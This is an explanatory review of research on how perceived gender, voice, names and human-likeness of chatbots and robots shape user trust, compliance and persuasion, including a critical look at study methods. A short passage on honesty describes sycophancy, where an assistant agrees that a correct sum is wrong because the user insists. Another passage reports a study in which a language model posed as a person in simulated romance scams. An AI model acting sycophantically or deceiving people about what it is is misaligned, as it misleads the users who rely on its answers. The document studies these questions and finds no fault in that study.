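# How Perceived Gender and Human-Likeness Affect User Trust in AI Assistants

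## What is being rated when users say they trust an assistant?

AI assistants are computer programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Most now run on a large language model, a system that learned to produce text by processing huge amounts of it. Assistants have a name, often a choice of voices, and sometimes a face. Since the early 1990s, researchers have studied how such features change people's responses to machines, and whether people trust a machine more when it seems male, female or simply human. This matters because many people believe what assistants tell them. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults and found that more than six in ten trusted chatbots at least somewhat on elections, health and legal matters.

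Some of that trust can have little to do with the system itself. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, told 403 American adults about a newly released chatbot, either DiscoveryAI from an American company or ZhengheAI from a Chinese one. Everyone actually chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against the participant's view on government surveillance or social media. Participants rated the supposedly American chatbot 0.26 standard deviations higher on good intentions, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance. They rated the two the same on competence. The arguments were also about equally persuasive under either name, moving participants an average of about ten points on a 100-point scale toward the position the chatbot defended.

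The timing of the questionnaire matters more than the size of the gap, because participants filled it in after reading the description but before using the chatbot. Their ratings, including the equal ones for competence, were therefore based only on a name, a paragraph of promotional text and their existing views of AI, America and China.

The underlying model in this experiment, the AI system that produces the answers, was GPT-4o. A persona is the name, voice, avatar and manner through which a company presents that system to users. Liu and colleagues changed the name and stated origin but kept the model the same. *Status processes in human-computer interactions* (2014) describes a similar experiment on gender, in which participants worked with a computer called James or Julie. Participants judged its performance the same under both names, but guessed that James would cost more to buy.

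A gender cue is any feature that leads users to attribute a gender to an assistant, such as a name like "James", a pronoun, a face or the pitch of a voice. Perceived gender is the gender they attribute, whether or not the designers intended one. Many users attribute none. Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, Enock and Margetts found that 46.6% saw them as ungendered, 25.1% as more male than female and 15.7% as more female than male.

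Human-likeness is how much a system looks, sounds or converses like a person, while anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human characteristics to it. An experimenter can change anthropomorphism without changing the system. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), participants watched videos that presented language models as companions, tools or machines. The companion video changed which mental capacities viewers attributed to the models, while the tool and machine videos had little such effect. Trust in the models' outputs also differed between the groups.

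### Ratings, behaviour and trustworthiness

A trust rating is a user's answer to a questionnaire about how trustworthy or dependable a system is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contains a typical one, based on a scale that McKnight and colleagues published in 2002. Participants who had used an AI system to check facts marked their agreement, from 1 to 5, with ten statements. Among them were:

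- "The AI system is competent and effective in fact-checking claims"
- "I would characterise the AI system as honest"
- "I would not hesitate to use the information the AI system supplied to me"

These items require users to judge the assistant's skill, judge its character and predict their own behaviour. One person could reasonably answer 5, 2 and 4, and averaging those scores would hide the differences.

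For this reason, many researchers separate trust in competence from trust in good intentions. Without that split, Liu and colleagues would have missed which kind of trust the Chinese label reduced. The two kinds of trust can also differ within one group. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), non-binary participants trusted the performance of language models more than women did, but their trust in the models' morality was about as low as women's.

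The scale that Liu and colleagues used is based on a theory that divides trust in a system's good intentions into benevolence, whether it cares about its users, and integrity, whether it is principled and reliable. People who rated a chatbot high on one nearly always rated it high on the other (the correlation was 0.97), so Liu and colleagues merged the two scores. This is a problem for measuring honesty by asking users, because a persona that merely seems kind may be rated as honest too.

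Compliance means the user does what the system advises or asks, which experimenters can observe directly. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) measured it by recording how much money participants donated across eight versions of a chatbot, each with a different personality. The study also collected trust ratings, which did not differ significantly between the versions (p = .06). Trust ratings did differ in *Vibe Check* (2025), where an assistant that expressed its personality moderately scored higher than one that barely expressed it.

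People can rely more on a source they say they trust less. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they trusted human experts more than AI, but they relied more on AI, largely because it was socially easier to approach. The study used interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it cannot show how common this pattern is, but it does show that users who give an assistant a low trust rating will not necessarily be cautious about relying on it.

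Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts all 100 answers shows perfect compliance, including with 20 wrong answers. A user who accepts only the 80 correct answers has lower compliance but avoids those errors. If a pleasant voice led this second user to accept 90 answers, the extra ten would all be wrong.

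Neither more trust nor less is therefore automatically an improvement. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, points out that a high or low trust score cannot establish good judgement. Good judgement depends on whether trust changes with evidence about the system's performance, and whether the user's action suits the risk. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) gives a military example of low trust. The US Army sent a robot called SWORD to Iraq in 2007. Malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly, so soldiers never used it in the field, and they may well have been right not to.

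A system's actual trustworthiness depends on how often it is correct, whether it misleads, and whether it does what its users need, and no questionnaire can settle that. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, participants exchanged messages with a person and with a language model that used a human name such as Jairam. They then rated both partners on a scale that psychologists had written for human relationships. One item asked how certain they were that the partner would turn up to a planned meeting. A language model cannot turn up to a meeting, so any agreement with that item about the model measured how well the deception had worked.

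### Honesty and deference

Honesty and model deference are two aspects of trustworthiness. An assistant is honest when it states what it has reason to believe, conveys its actual uncertainty, and does not mislead the user. It is deferential when it gives way to the user's view or wishes, which is often appropriate, as when someone asks for shorter paragraphs. Researchers call it sycophancy when the assistant gives way against the evidence, for instance by agreeing that a correct sum is wrong because the user insists. Users could give a sycophantic assistant very high trust ratings even though it is misleading them.

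The word "deference" can describe either the user yielding to the machine or the machine yielding to the user. In this report, "compliance" means that a user yields to a machine's advice or request, and "model deference" always means that the machine yields.

A persona's deference is sometimes hard to separate from the model's. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), users adjusted a chatbot's personality with eight sliders, one labelled "Subservience". The slider settings went into the model's instructions, so moving one could change the answers as well as their presentation.

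### Computers as social actors

Much of the research on gender in machines goes back to Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University. He and his colleagues argued that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to one another, even though they know a computer is not a person. Nass presented early results in a talk at Stanford, *Computers Are Social Actors* (1992). *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) followed with evidence that even computer-literate people treat different voices as distinct agents. Participants gave more weight to praise for a computer's work when it came in a different voice from the one used during the work, much as people discount boasting.

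*The Media Equation*, Griffin's textbook chapter on the theory, describes the method. The experimenter takes an established finding about how people treat each other, replaces one of the people with a machine, and runs the experiment again. In one such experiment, decades before companies sold chatbots with personas, two computers offered the same amount of help with a desert survival problem. "Max" gave its advice with certainty, and "Linus" offered tentative suggestions. Students with dominant personalities were more attracted to Max, and submissive students to Linus.

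Nass, Moon and Green (1997) applied the method to gender. Forty participants worked with talking computers whose only gender cue was the voice. One computer, with a male or female voice, tutored them on "computers and technology" and on "love and relationships". A second computer, also with a male or female voice, then praised the tutor's performance. The results matched all three stereotypes the experimenters tested. Participants found the female-voiced tutor more informative about love and less informative about technology. They gave a male-voiced computer more credit for its praise and found that praise more convincing. The experimenters had not misled them about where the voices came from. Afterwards, all the participants said that the voice's gender made no difference and that stereotyping a computer would be ludicrous.

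A later experiment replaced the recordings with obviously synthetic speech, pitched at 220 hertz for the female voice and 115 hertz for the male. The computer argued for one option in each of a series of dilemmas. Participants accepted the male-sounding computer's suggestion more often, but they rated the voice of their own gender as more trustworthy.

The cause of such responses is a separate dispute. In his 1992 talk, Nass described them as anthropomorphism. By 2000, he and Moon had concluded that anthropomorphism could not explain them, because participants denied thinking of the machine as a person. Nass and Moon instead proposed "mindless" habit, in which a cue such as a voice triggers a social rule before the user considers whether the rule makes sense.

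These experiments made gender in machines a research question. If pitch alone could bring out stereotypes in people who denied holding them, then a company's choice of voice also influenced whose advice users would take. The original evidence was thin, though. In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (2024), Jones and Zellou ran a similar tutoring session with 85 students, about twice the original sample, and four of Amazon's synthetic voices. The tutor stereotype did not reappear. Voice gender had no effect on what students remembered or on their ratings of competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likability. Students were still paying attention to the voices, since they rated Spanish-accented ones as less competent. However, the text also appeared on the screen, which may have weakened the voice's effect, and the study did not test the 1997 result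 about praise because no second computer delivered any.

People sometimes trust a female voice more than a male one. In an experiment co-authored by the psychologist Chris Mayhorn and described by National Geographic, participants did so for advice about medication. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) pooled 44 estimates of how social cues in general affect trust in social robots and found a small effect overall.

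### Reading a rating

A confounder is a third factor that influences both the thing compared and the outcome, and so distorts the comparison. For example, a seaside café may get better reviews than a café beside an office block even if its coffee is no better, because people on holiday are more likely to visit it and more likely to be in a generous mood when they write the review.

It is easy to make the same mistake with assistants, because many of them let users pick a voice. Enock and Margetts found that people who used chatbots at least weekly had roughly three to four and a half times the odds of trusting what chatbots told them, compared with everyone else. If frequent users preferred the female voice, it would get higher trust ratings even if the voice itself had no effect on trust. Random assignment removes this problem. The DiscoveryAI experiment assigned names to participants at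 random, so the gap can be attributed to the name and its description.

Good performance can also lead people to give a robot a persona. Hancock and colleagues mention a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it promotions and Purple Hearts for its work. A survey of that unit might well have found more trust in robots with names, but that trust could have come from the robot's performance rather than its name.

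Comparing assistants from two companies is even harder, because each underlying model has its own name, voice and manner, and users rate the whole package. Whether the persona should count as a confounder or as part of the product depends on the purpose of the comparison. Ratings do carry some information about the machine. In the studies that Hancock and colleagues pooled, a robot's performance correlated with trust at 0.34, more strongly than attributes such as its personality or human-likeness did. But Liu and colleagues produced a gap in trust by giving one model two names, and the gap appeared before anyone had used either chatbot. A gap of that size between two real assistants could come from the models or from the labels, and it would be impossible to determine which from the scores alone.

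## How do people come to see a gender in a machine?

*Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022) divides the process into two steps: encoding, in which designers give a machine gender cues, and decoding, in which users attribute a gender to it. Users can attribute a gender to a machine even if its designers gave it no such cues. People do so even with the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner. In one of the 46 studies that *Gender and Robots* (Widder, 2022) reviews, people were as likely to give the Roomba a female name as a male one.

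Different users can also see different genders in the same machine. *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* (Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Pepper, a humanoid robot with an ambiguous body shape. People may see it as a boy in Japan and as a woman in Western countries, where it was marketed differently. An experimenter therefore cannot infer a robot's perceived gender from its design alone and has to ask the people who use it.

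### Gender cues

Perugia and Lisy reviewed 35 papers from 2005 to 2021, with 3,902 participants in total. They included only experiments that presented the same humanoid robot as at least two genders, which made it easy to identify the cues the experimenters had added.

Voice was by far the most common cue: 28 studies used it, nine of them on its own. Most experimenters took the standard male and female voices from commercial speech software and did not explain their choice. The few who did pointed to pitch. Listeners tend to hear a voice with a fundamental frequency of about 110 hertz as male and one of about 210 hertz as female. It is hard to predict which gender they will hear in a voice between these values. When one team dampened a robot's female voice, 73% of participants misjudged its gender and 70% gave it a man's name.

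Sixteen studies used names, usually in pairs such as James and Mary or Nero and Nera. Only one relied on pronouns. Its experimenters called the robot Taylor in both conditions and changed only "he" to "she".

Japanese speakers choose between several words for "I", and the choice is a subtler cue to gender. In *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024), participants perceived ChatGPT as feminine when it called itself "atashi" and as masculine when it used "boku" or "ore". They found "watashi" more feminine in phonetic characters than in kanji (characters borrowed from Chinese), where they mostly judged it ambiguous or genderless.

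Visual cues were less common in the studies that Perugia and Lisy reviewed, and many were plain stereotypes:

- **Face (six studies):** Female versions had pinker or more sharply defined lips, and often thinner eyebrows.
- **Clothing (three studies):** One team gave the male robot a man's hat and the female robot pink earmuffs. Another used a bow tie and a ribbon.
- **Colour (three studies):** Male robots were blue and female robots pink.
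- **Hair (two studies):** One team gave the male version short hair and the female version long hair.
- **Body shape (two studies):** In drawings of a robot, the male version's waist measured 0.9 of its hips. The female version's waist measured half of its hips, and its shoulders were a fifth narrower.

Experimenters often combined these cues. Nineteen of the 28 studies that used voice added a name, a face or another cue, so their results cannot show which cue participants responded to. Some cues also varied in more than gender. In one pair of faces, the female version appeared to have bigger eyes and whiter skin, either of which might affect people's responses.

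Most humanoid robots outside these experiments do not look female. In *The Shape of Our Bias* (2022), 153 people rated the robots in ABOT, a database of humanoid robots, on femininity, masculinity, gender neutrality and age, and saw the vast majority as masculine or neutral. Legs and a torso made a robot seem more masculine, while surface details such as eyelashes and clothing made it seem more feminine. Engineers who add legs so that a robot can walk may unintentionally make it look masculine, whereas eyelashes are usually a deliberate choice. Men gave the robots higher femininity ratings than women did.

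### Why a machine without cues is not neutral

People may see a robot as male even when it has no gender cues, so an experimenter can't rely on leaving the cues out to get a neutral comparison. In a 2016 experiment by Eun Hwa Jung and colleagues at Penn State University, a robot approached each of 144 participants, greeted them and played two short song clips. There were six versions of the robot. Two had a man's hat or pink earmuffs on the body, two had the hat or earmuffs on a face shown on the screen, one had female cues in both places, and one had no gender cues. According to Penn State's *Altering a robot's gender and social roles may be a screen change*, all six used the same gender-neutral voice, and participants assumed that the robot without cues was male.

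Reviewers disagree about how male the robot without gender cues seemed. Perugia and Lisy report that participants saw it as more male than the robot with male cues, while Widder reports the opposite. In either case, comparing the "neutral" robot with the male one would have meant comparing two robots that participants saw as male.

Widder also objects that the experiment used a single robot, so it shows only that people saw that robot as male. This criticism is fair, but other studies in his review also suggest that people tend to see robots as male. When older adults drew a robot, most gave it male or gender-neutral features. When people named a robot that had no human features, only 1% of the names were female. At a hospital in California, many staff spoke of a delivery robot as a man, some before they had seen it, although it did not look human and could speak in either a male or a female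 voice.

A design meant to be gender-neutral can also fail to look neutral. In one study reviewed by Perugia and Lisy, researchers used software with a gender slider to make male, female and neutral faces for a robot. Participants' gender ratings for the neutral and male faces did not differ significantly. With only 48 participants, the study could have missed a small difference, but its results give no reason to treat the neutral face as a midpoint between male and female.

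People also tend to see chatbots as male, although how strong this tendency appears depends on the question. *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) reports five studies with 1,552 participants. In the first, people watched a one-minute video of ChatGPT doing a task such as explaining evolution or helping with code. Of those who had to choose between male and female, 75% chose male. The second study added "neutral" as an option, and 93% chose it, while 7% chose male and nobody chose female.

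Most of these participants evidently did not think of ChatGPT as a man, but they leaned towards male when they had to choose a gender. The UK survey by Enock and Margetts, which offered an ungendered option, found a similar lean among regular users. An experimenter could therefore report a strong male default or almost none, depending on which answers participants were offered.

In a less direct test, Wong and Kim asked 400 people what human name they would give ChatGPT, and then which gender they associated with that name. Participants classed 15% of the names as neither male nor female, and 81% of the rest as male. The most popular name was Chad, probably because it sounds like "ChatGPT", but 78% were still male after Wong and Kim removed every name beginning with "Ch".

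The default perception of ChatGPT as male can reverse when people see it give emotional support. In the fifth study, 300 people watched ChatGPT either summarise text or give a user emotional support. The first group rated it as slightly more male than female, and the second rated it as slightly more female than male. The groups' ratings differed by a moderate 0.56 standard deviations.

*The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result by Han and colleagues, in which people's default of seeing a chatbot as male weakened to roughly neutral when it had a nursing role. People seem to see AI as male when its work suggests competence and reasoning, and as female when it suggests care. Assigning a chatbot a job in an experiment may therefore also affect which gender participants see in it.

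### Gender in text alone

A chatbot's wording can also carry gender cues, even if it has no name, voice or face. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *A Cracked Mirror*, tested this in October 2026 with 1,060 American adults. Each participant had five three-minute text chats with one of three models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. Participants knew they were talking to AI.

Before each chat, the software randomly assigned the model one of seven instructions, from "very masculine" to "very feminine" language. It also assigned a topic (sport, relationships or commuting) or left the topic open. The model had no name, and participants could not ask about its gender. After each chat, they rated their partner on the same seven-point scale. The experiment produced 5,264 usable chats:

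| Language the model was told to use | Average rating (0 = very masculine, 6 = very feminine) |
|---|---|
| Very masculine (0) | 1.76 |
| Moderately masculine (1) | 1.98 |
| Slightly masculine (2) | 2.27 |
| Neither masculine nor feminine (3) | 2.73 |
| Slightly feminine (4) | 3.52 |
| Moderately feminine (5) | 3.88 |
| Very feminine (6) | 4.27 |

The average ratings followed the instructions but spanned only 2.5 points, while the instructions ran from 0 to 6. Participants rated a model with the "very masculine" instruction, on average, as little more than slightly masculine. Most participants may have seen a mild version of the intended gender, or they may have disagreed with one another. If half the participants rated a chat 6 and the other half rated it 3, the average would be 4.5 even though nobody had chosen 4 or 5. Individual ratings did vary widely, with a standard deviation of about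 1.4 points for each instruction.

Models given the "neither" instruction were rated slightly masculine, 0.27 points below the middle of the scale. This fits the male default that Wong and Kim found, but it does not show how people see these models in ordinary use, because the models had been instructed to avoid gendered language. At the middle levels, women rated the models as slightly more masculine than men did. Among models with masculine instructions, those discussing sport seemed the most masculine and those discussing relationships the least.

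Participants said they judged a model's gender by its writing style or the subject it discussed. Models instructed to be feminine wrote longer replies, used interjections such as "aww" and called people "sweetie". Models instructed to be masculine wrote shorter, more direct replies. One participant rated a "very feminine" model as slightly masculine because its knowledge of mixed martial arts reminded her of her husband or brother. Another counted football as a masculine cue, then remembered that she, a woman, had watched a game the day before.

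These explanations suggest that gender is hard to study in text. An experimenter can change a robot's name without changing its speech, but a chatbot that writes in a more feminine style may also be warmer, wordier and more familiar. If users trusted it more, any of these differences could be the cause.

The experiment also cannot show how often people think about a chatbot's gender without prompting, because Fadaei and colleagues told participants from the start to judge it. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) cites earlier research in which text-only chats often did not activate gender stereotypes.

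### Personality in male and female voices

Listeners also infer personality from a voice, and the voice's gender may affect how well they do so. Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, tested this with 388 students from a computing course. They collected recordings from people who had filled in a personality questionnaire, then chose an introverted man, an extroverted man, an introverted woman and an extroverted woman. They used speech software with identical settings to make a synthetic copy of each voice, and all four copies read the same passage about job burnout.

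Each student heard either the two female voices or the two male voices, and rated how extroverted each one sounded. The 195 students who heard the female voices could tell them apart, with a correlation of 0.53 between their ratings and the intended personality. For the 193 who heard the male voices, the correlation was almost zero. Hackney and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared only the first voice each student heard.

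This was not because the men had more similar personalities. On a scale from 1 to 7, the men rated their own extroversion at 1 and 7, while the women rated theirs at 2.35 and 7. But people who describe themselves as introverted do not necessarily sound introverted, and the introverted man also had a noticeable southern US accent. Nobody measured whether the voices differed in pitch, speed or other features that might convey extroversion.

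The larger problem is that the study used only one voice of each kind. Although it had hundreds of listeners, it compared just two women and two men, and another four speakers might have produced the opposite result. The study is therefore weak evidence that extroversion is generally easier to hear in female voices. It better supports the narrower claim that the same production method can give one voice the intended personality and fail with another.

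### Checking what participants perceived

Hackney and colleagues noticed the failure because they asked listeners how extroverted the voices sounded. If they had asked only how much people trusted the two male voices, and had found no difference, they might have concluded that extroversion does not affect trust, when the listeners had not heard a difference in extroversion. Experimenters avoid this mistake with a manipulation check, which tests whether participants perceived the feature that the experimenter meant to vary.

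In many experiments on gender, researchers do not check whether participants perceived the machine's gender as intended. Of the 35 papers that Perugia and Lisy reviewed, 19 reported a statistical test of the gender manipulation. Another three included a question about the robot's gender but no analysis of the answers, and 13 had no check. Seaborn and colleagues found the same problem in a review that also covered chatbots and other agents. They excluded 54 of the 191 papers they assessed because the experimenters had varied the agent's gender without measuring whether anyone perceived it.

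Fifteen of the 19 papers with such checks in Perugia and Lisy's review reported that participants perceived the robot's gender as intended. The partial failures all came from studies with a neutral robot, a robot with conflicting cues or an altered voice. Experimenters can therefore probably rely on an ordinary male or female voice to convey the intended gender, but a check is essential for anything more ambiguous.

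Researchers most often check how people perceive a robot's gender with a single scale from masculine to feminine. Seaborn and colleagues criticise this scale because it treats the two as opposites. A person who picks the middle could mean that the robot seems both masculine and feminine, or that it seems neither.

Rating masculinity and femininity on separate scales avoids this problem. In *The effects of gender and personality of robot assistants on customers’ acceptance*, 21 business students watched a video of a robot playing a board game and rated its masculinity and femininity, each out of 5. The male version scored 4.45 for masculinity and 1.50 for femininity, and the female version scored 1.63 for masculinity and 4.41 for femininity.

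Single scales are also easy to misread. In *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2018) gave a robot adviser a male or female face and voice and asked 72 participants to rate it between masculine and feminine. They reported averages of 5.50 for the male robot and 6.07 for the female one. Perugia and Lisy took this as a significant but unimpressive difference, a reading that would put both robots near the same end of the scale.

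However, Ghazali and colleagues wrote that all the participants had perceived the robot's gender correctly. They seem to have reported how masculine the male robot was and how feminine the female robot was, so the two numbers are on opposite scales. The spread of the answers supports this reading, because a gap of only 0.57 points would not have been statistically significant with 72 participants, yet the reported difference was very large.

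People may rate two robots or voices as significantly different in gender and still place them in the same category. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023), participants rated three voices on a scale where 1 meant feminine, 3 ambiguous and 5 masculine. The feminine voice averaged 1.14, the masculine voice 4.89, and the voice intended to be ambiguous 3.93.

All three differences were significant, so the manipulation worked by that standard, but on average listeners heard the "ambiguous" voice as somewhat masculine. Its rating was about one point from the masculine voice's and almost three from the feminine voice's. Listeners also found it more robotic than the other two. If they had trusted it less than the masculine voice, the reason could have been that it sounded less masculine or that it sounded less human.

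## Does a robot's perceived gender change trust and compliance?

Most experiments have found no overall difference in how much people trust male and female robots. However, most were too small to detect a modest difference, and those that did find one had conflicting results about which robot people trust more. There is clearer evidence that people apply gender stereotypes to robots. They tend to see female robots as warmer and male robots as more assertive, and to think each is better suited to work they associate with that gender.

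Perugia and Lisy provide the broadest overview, reviewing 35 papers with 132 outcome measures, from likability ratings to the amount of money people donated. For each measure, they recorded whether there was a main effect, meaning an overall difference between the versions of the robot, or an interaction, meaning a difference that depended on another factor. For example, if men trusted the female robot more and women trusted the male robot more, there could be an interaction without a main effect.

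Robot gender had a main effect on 22 of the 132 measures (17%) and interacted with other factors on 32 (24%). It had no main effect on any of the 10 measures of competence, 15 of likability, 8 of acceptance or 3 of credibility. The main effects were mostly on stereotypes, and many came from experiments in which people only looked at a picture. In one of these, Eyssel and Hegel (2012) showed 60 people pictures of a robot with short or long hair. Participants thought the short-haired version was better suited to stereotypically male tasks and the long-haired version to stereotypically female ones.

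### What a count of significant results can show

Experimenters usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If robot gender had no effect, about 6.6 of the 132 measures would still have come out significant, but more than three times that many did.

However, this comparison treats the measures as independent, although many came from the same participants. If the people who happen to meet the female robot are in a better mood, they may rate it higher on warmth, closeness and trust, and one chance difference is then counted as three effects. Researchers are also more likely to publish an experiment if they found a difference.

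The count may also leave out real effects, because small experiments often miss them. Half of the experiments that varied gender had fewer than 80 participants, or about 40 per version of the robot if there were two. With groups of that size, a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations would be significant only about 14% of the time. If robot gender changed all 132 measures by that much, we would expect about 19 significant results, which is close to the actual 22.

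A small effect on every measure could therefore produce nearly the same total as a large effect on a few. A large effect on a few fits the details better, because a small effect on every measure should have produced about five significant results among the 36 measures of competence, likability, acceptance and credibility, and there were none.

Some of the entries are also uncertain. In one experiment, people talked to a robot about first dates. Perugia and Lisy write in their text that participants said more words to the female robot, but their table shows the opposite. The total of 3,902 participants also counts 58 people twice, because two papers reported on the same experiment, and includes 100 from an experiment that did not vary the robot's gender.

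### Conflicting results on trust

Bernotat and colleagues (2017) showed 83 people a drawing of a robot with a male or female body shape. Participants reported more affective trust (based on feelings about the robot) and more cognitive trust (based on judgements of its ability) in the female robot. The team had not expected the result for cognitive trust, but found it again in 2021 with 107 people. This replication counts in the result's favour, since Perugia and Lisy found very few replications in this field. But the participants saw only a drawing and had no advice to evaluate, so the result may not apply to a robot that people have talked to.

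Law and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments that gave different results. Participants watched an illustrated story in which a supervisor reproached a worker for a mistake and left the room, and a robot colleague then responded to the worker. In the first experiment, with 198 people, participants trusted the male robot more than the female one. In the second, with 421 people, the robot's gender made no difference to trust. A real effect should have been easier to find in the larger sample, but the second experiment was not an exact repeat, because it varied the robot's performance instead of its emotional intelligence.

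Other researchers found no effect. Bryant and colleagues (2020) showed 150 people a video of the robot Pepper in a male, female or neutral version. The version did not affect how competent people thought Pepper would be in various occupations, or how much they trusted that competence. Neuteboom and de Graaf (2021) measured trust in a robot's capacity separately from moral trust, and neither changed with the robot's gender. Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2020) asked 129 children whether a robot would keep a secret and tell the truth, among other questions. Their answers did not depend on whether the robot had a male or female face.

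*Gendered anthropomorphism in human–robot interaction* (Zhu, Su and Zheng, 2025) found one of the largest reported differences in trust between female and male robots. Students in southern China worked through 20 difficult visual puzzles while a robot assistant, pictured on the screen as a woman or a man, suggested answers. They rated their trust in the female robot at 6.77 on a 9-point scale and in the male robot at 5.97, a difference of about half a standard deviation. They rated the two almost equally capable (6.20 and 6.02) and almost equally attractive (5.60 and 5.56).

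The gap may have come from differences between the students rather than the robots. Zhu and colleagues describe the assignment as random, but they recruited the students from two classrooms, and each classroom saw a different robot. If one class was more trusting, was in a better mood or knew the experimenter, its ratings would have differed anyway. The paper also gives group sizes of 75 and 85, which add up to 160, for an experiment with 130 participants.

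Zhu and colleagues also argue that trust explains why students paired with the female robot were more willing to take on the puzzles (6.83 against 6.09). The order of the questions weakens this argument, because students stated their willingness before they started the puzzles and rated their trust only after they had finished. Their trust ratings could therefore reflect experiences during the puzzles, which could not have affected their earlier answers about willingness.

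### Robots in male and female jobs

If people trust a robot more when its gender suits its job, that might explain some of these conflicts. Role congruity is the fit between a speaker's perceived gender and the stereotype attached to the task or opinion. A male security guard and a female nurse both have high role congruity.

Tay and colleagues (2014) had 164 people meet a robot called John or Joan in either a healthcare or a security scenario. People felt more positive about the female healthcare robot and the male security robot. But as Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019) point out in *Trusting Robocop*, trust did not depend on whether the robot's gender matched the stereotype for its job.

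Robots sometimes do better when their gender doesn't match the stereotype of the task. Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel (2017) had 120 people solve tasks from stereotypically male or female academic fields with a robot's help. Those who worked on a stereotypically male task with a female robot were the most eager to meet the robot again. When Pfeifer and Lugrin (2018) had 45 women learn web programming with a robot, the women learned most from a female robot that used stereotypically male teaching material.

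The effect may be different in restaurants, hotels and shops. Seo (2022) found that a female service robot gave customers more pleasure and satisfaction than a male one. Perugia and Lisy suggest that people are used to seeing women in service jobs, so a female robot immediately seems right for the role. But customers can be satisfied with a robot's service without trusting what it says.

### Donations and advice

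Siegel, Breazeal and Norton (2009), in *Persuasive Robotics*, measured compliance through donations of real money. They paid each of the 134 participants five dollars. A robot called Nexi, with a recorded male or female voice, then described its hardware and software, argued that the unequal distribution of technology was one of the world's most important problems, and asked for a donation.

Donations clustered at zero and the full five dollars, so the researchers compared how many people gave anything. According to a summary on CSTWiki, a university course wiki, 83% gave to the female robot and 56% to the male one. If half of the participants met each version, the 95% confidence interval for this 27-point gap is about 12 to 42 points. This is good evidence that the voice affected whether people donated in this experiment, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

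The gap came mainly from men. Women gave more often to the female robot when someone else was present, but tended to favour the male one when alone, though not significantly. MIT Media Lab's *Persuasive Robotics*, a summary of the wider project, reports that people were more likely to donate if others had seen them shake the robot's hand. Some people may therefore have donated because others were watching rather than because of the robot.

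Far more people gave money to the female robot, but trust ratings for the two robots did not differ significantly overall. Men rated the female robot as more trustworthy (82.8%, against 74.7% for the male robot), while women rated the male robot as more trustworthy (81.6%, against 77.4% for the female robot). When the researchers analysed men and women separately, only the men's preference was clear.

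Two teams later ran their own versions of the donation experiment. Makenova and colleagues (2018) also found that a female robot received more money, but they had only 36 participants. You and Lin (2019) tested 64 people and found no effect on donations, trust, credibility or engagement. Their result is weak evidence against the original finding, because a study with 32 people per voice would have about a one-in-three chance of missing a gap as large as 83% versus 56%.

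Powers and Kiesler (2006) studied advice instead of donations. They showed 98 people a video of a robot giving health advice, and varied its voice and the shape of its face. A short chin made the robot look like a child and a long chin made it look like an adult. They then asked whether participants would follow the advice:

| Version of the robot | Participants who said they would follow its advice |
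|---|---|
| Childlike, male voice | 100% |
| Childlike, female voice | 91% |
| Adult-like, male voice | 91% |
| Adult-like, female voice | 50% |

That 50% is imprecise because it probably comes from a small group. Powers and Kiesler used two voices, a dampened version of each, and two chin shapes, which makes eight combinations. If the groups were equal, each had about 12 participants, so 50% would be six people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 75%. Participants also only said what they would do. The result is a reason to run a larger experiment on health advice, but it does not establish that people generally reject such advice from female robots.

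Ghazali and colleagues recorded how often people chose to rely on a robot. Their 72 participants each made ten choices of ingredients for an alien's drink, and each choice had one right answer. Making a choice themselves cost participants one credit, and letting the robot adviser choose cost two. They asked the female adviser for help 5.03 times on average and the male adviser 4.59 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust ratings did not differ by the robot's gender either.

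The robot's expression mattered much more. Its trust ratings were nearly a standard deviation higher with upturned eyebrows and lips than with downturned ones, and participants asked it for help about one more time in the ten rounds. An experimenter who gives the male and female versions of a robot slightly different expressions could easily mistake an effect of the expression for an effect of gender.

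Ghazali and colleagues also measured reactance, the resistance people feel when someone threatens their freedom to choose. The robot gave orders such as "You are obliged to pick the third design", because an earlier study of theirs had found that forceful language from a robot led to more compliance and less reactance. Overall reactance was almost the same whether the robot's gender matched the participant's (1.47) or not (1.52, p = .80). Participants with a mismatched robot wrote down more negative thoughts about it, a difference on the border of significance (p = .05), but they reported slightly less anger. These results support a much weaker claim than the one in the paper's summary, which states that people felt more reactance towards a robot of the opposite gender.

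Experiments have not consistently found either male or female robots more persuasive. Thellman and colleagues (2018) had a male or female robot explain to 118 people why they should not be afraid of robots, and the robot's gender did not affect how persuasive it was. Lavi Peng and colleagues at Penn State asked 239 people to imagine a restaurant robot, coloured grey or pink, recommending a breakfast burrito. The grey "male" robot was more persuasive only to women who felt they had little power over others or their surroundings (Neuroscience News, *Robot Gender and Design Influence Customer Choices*).

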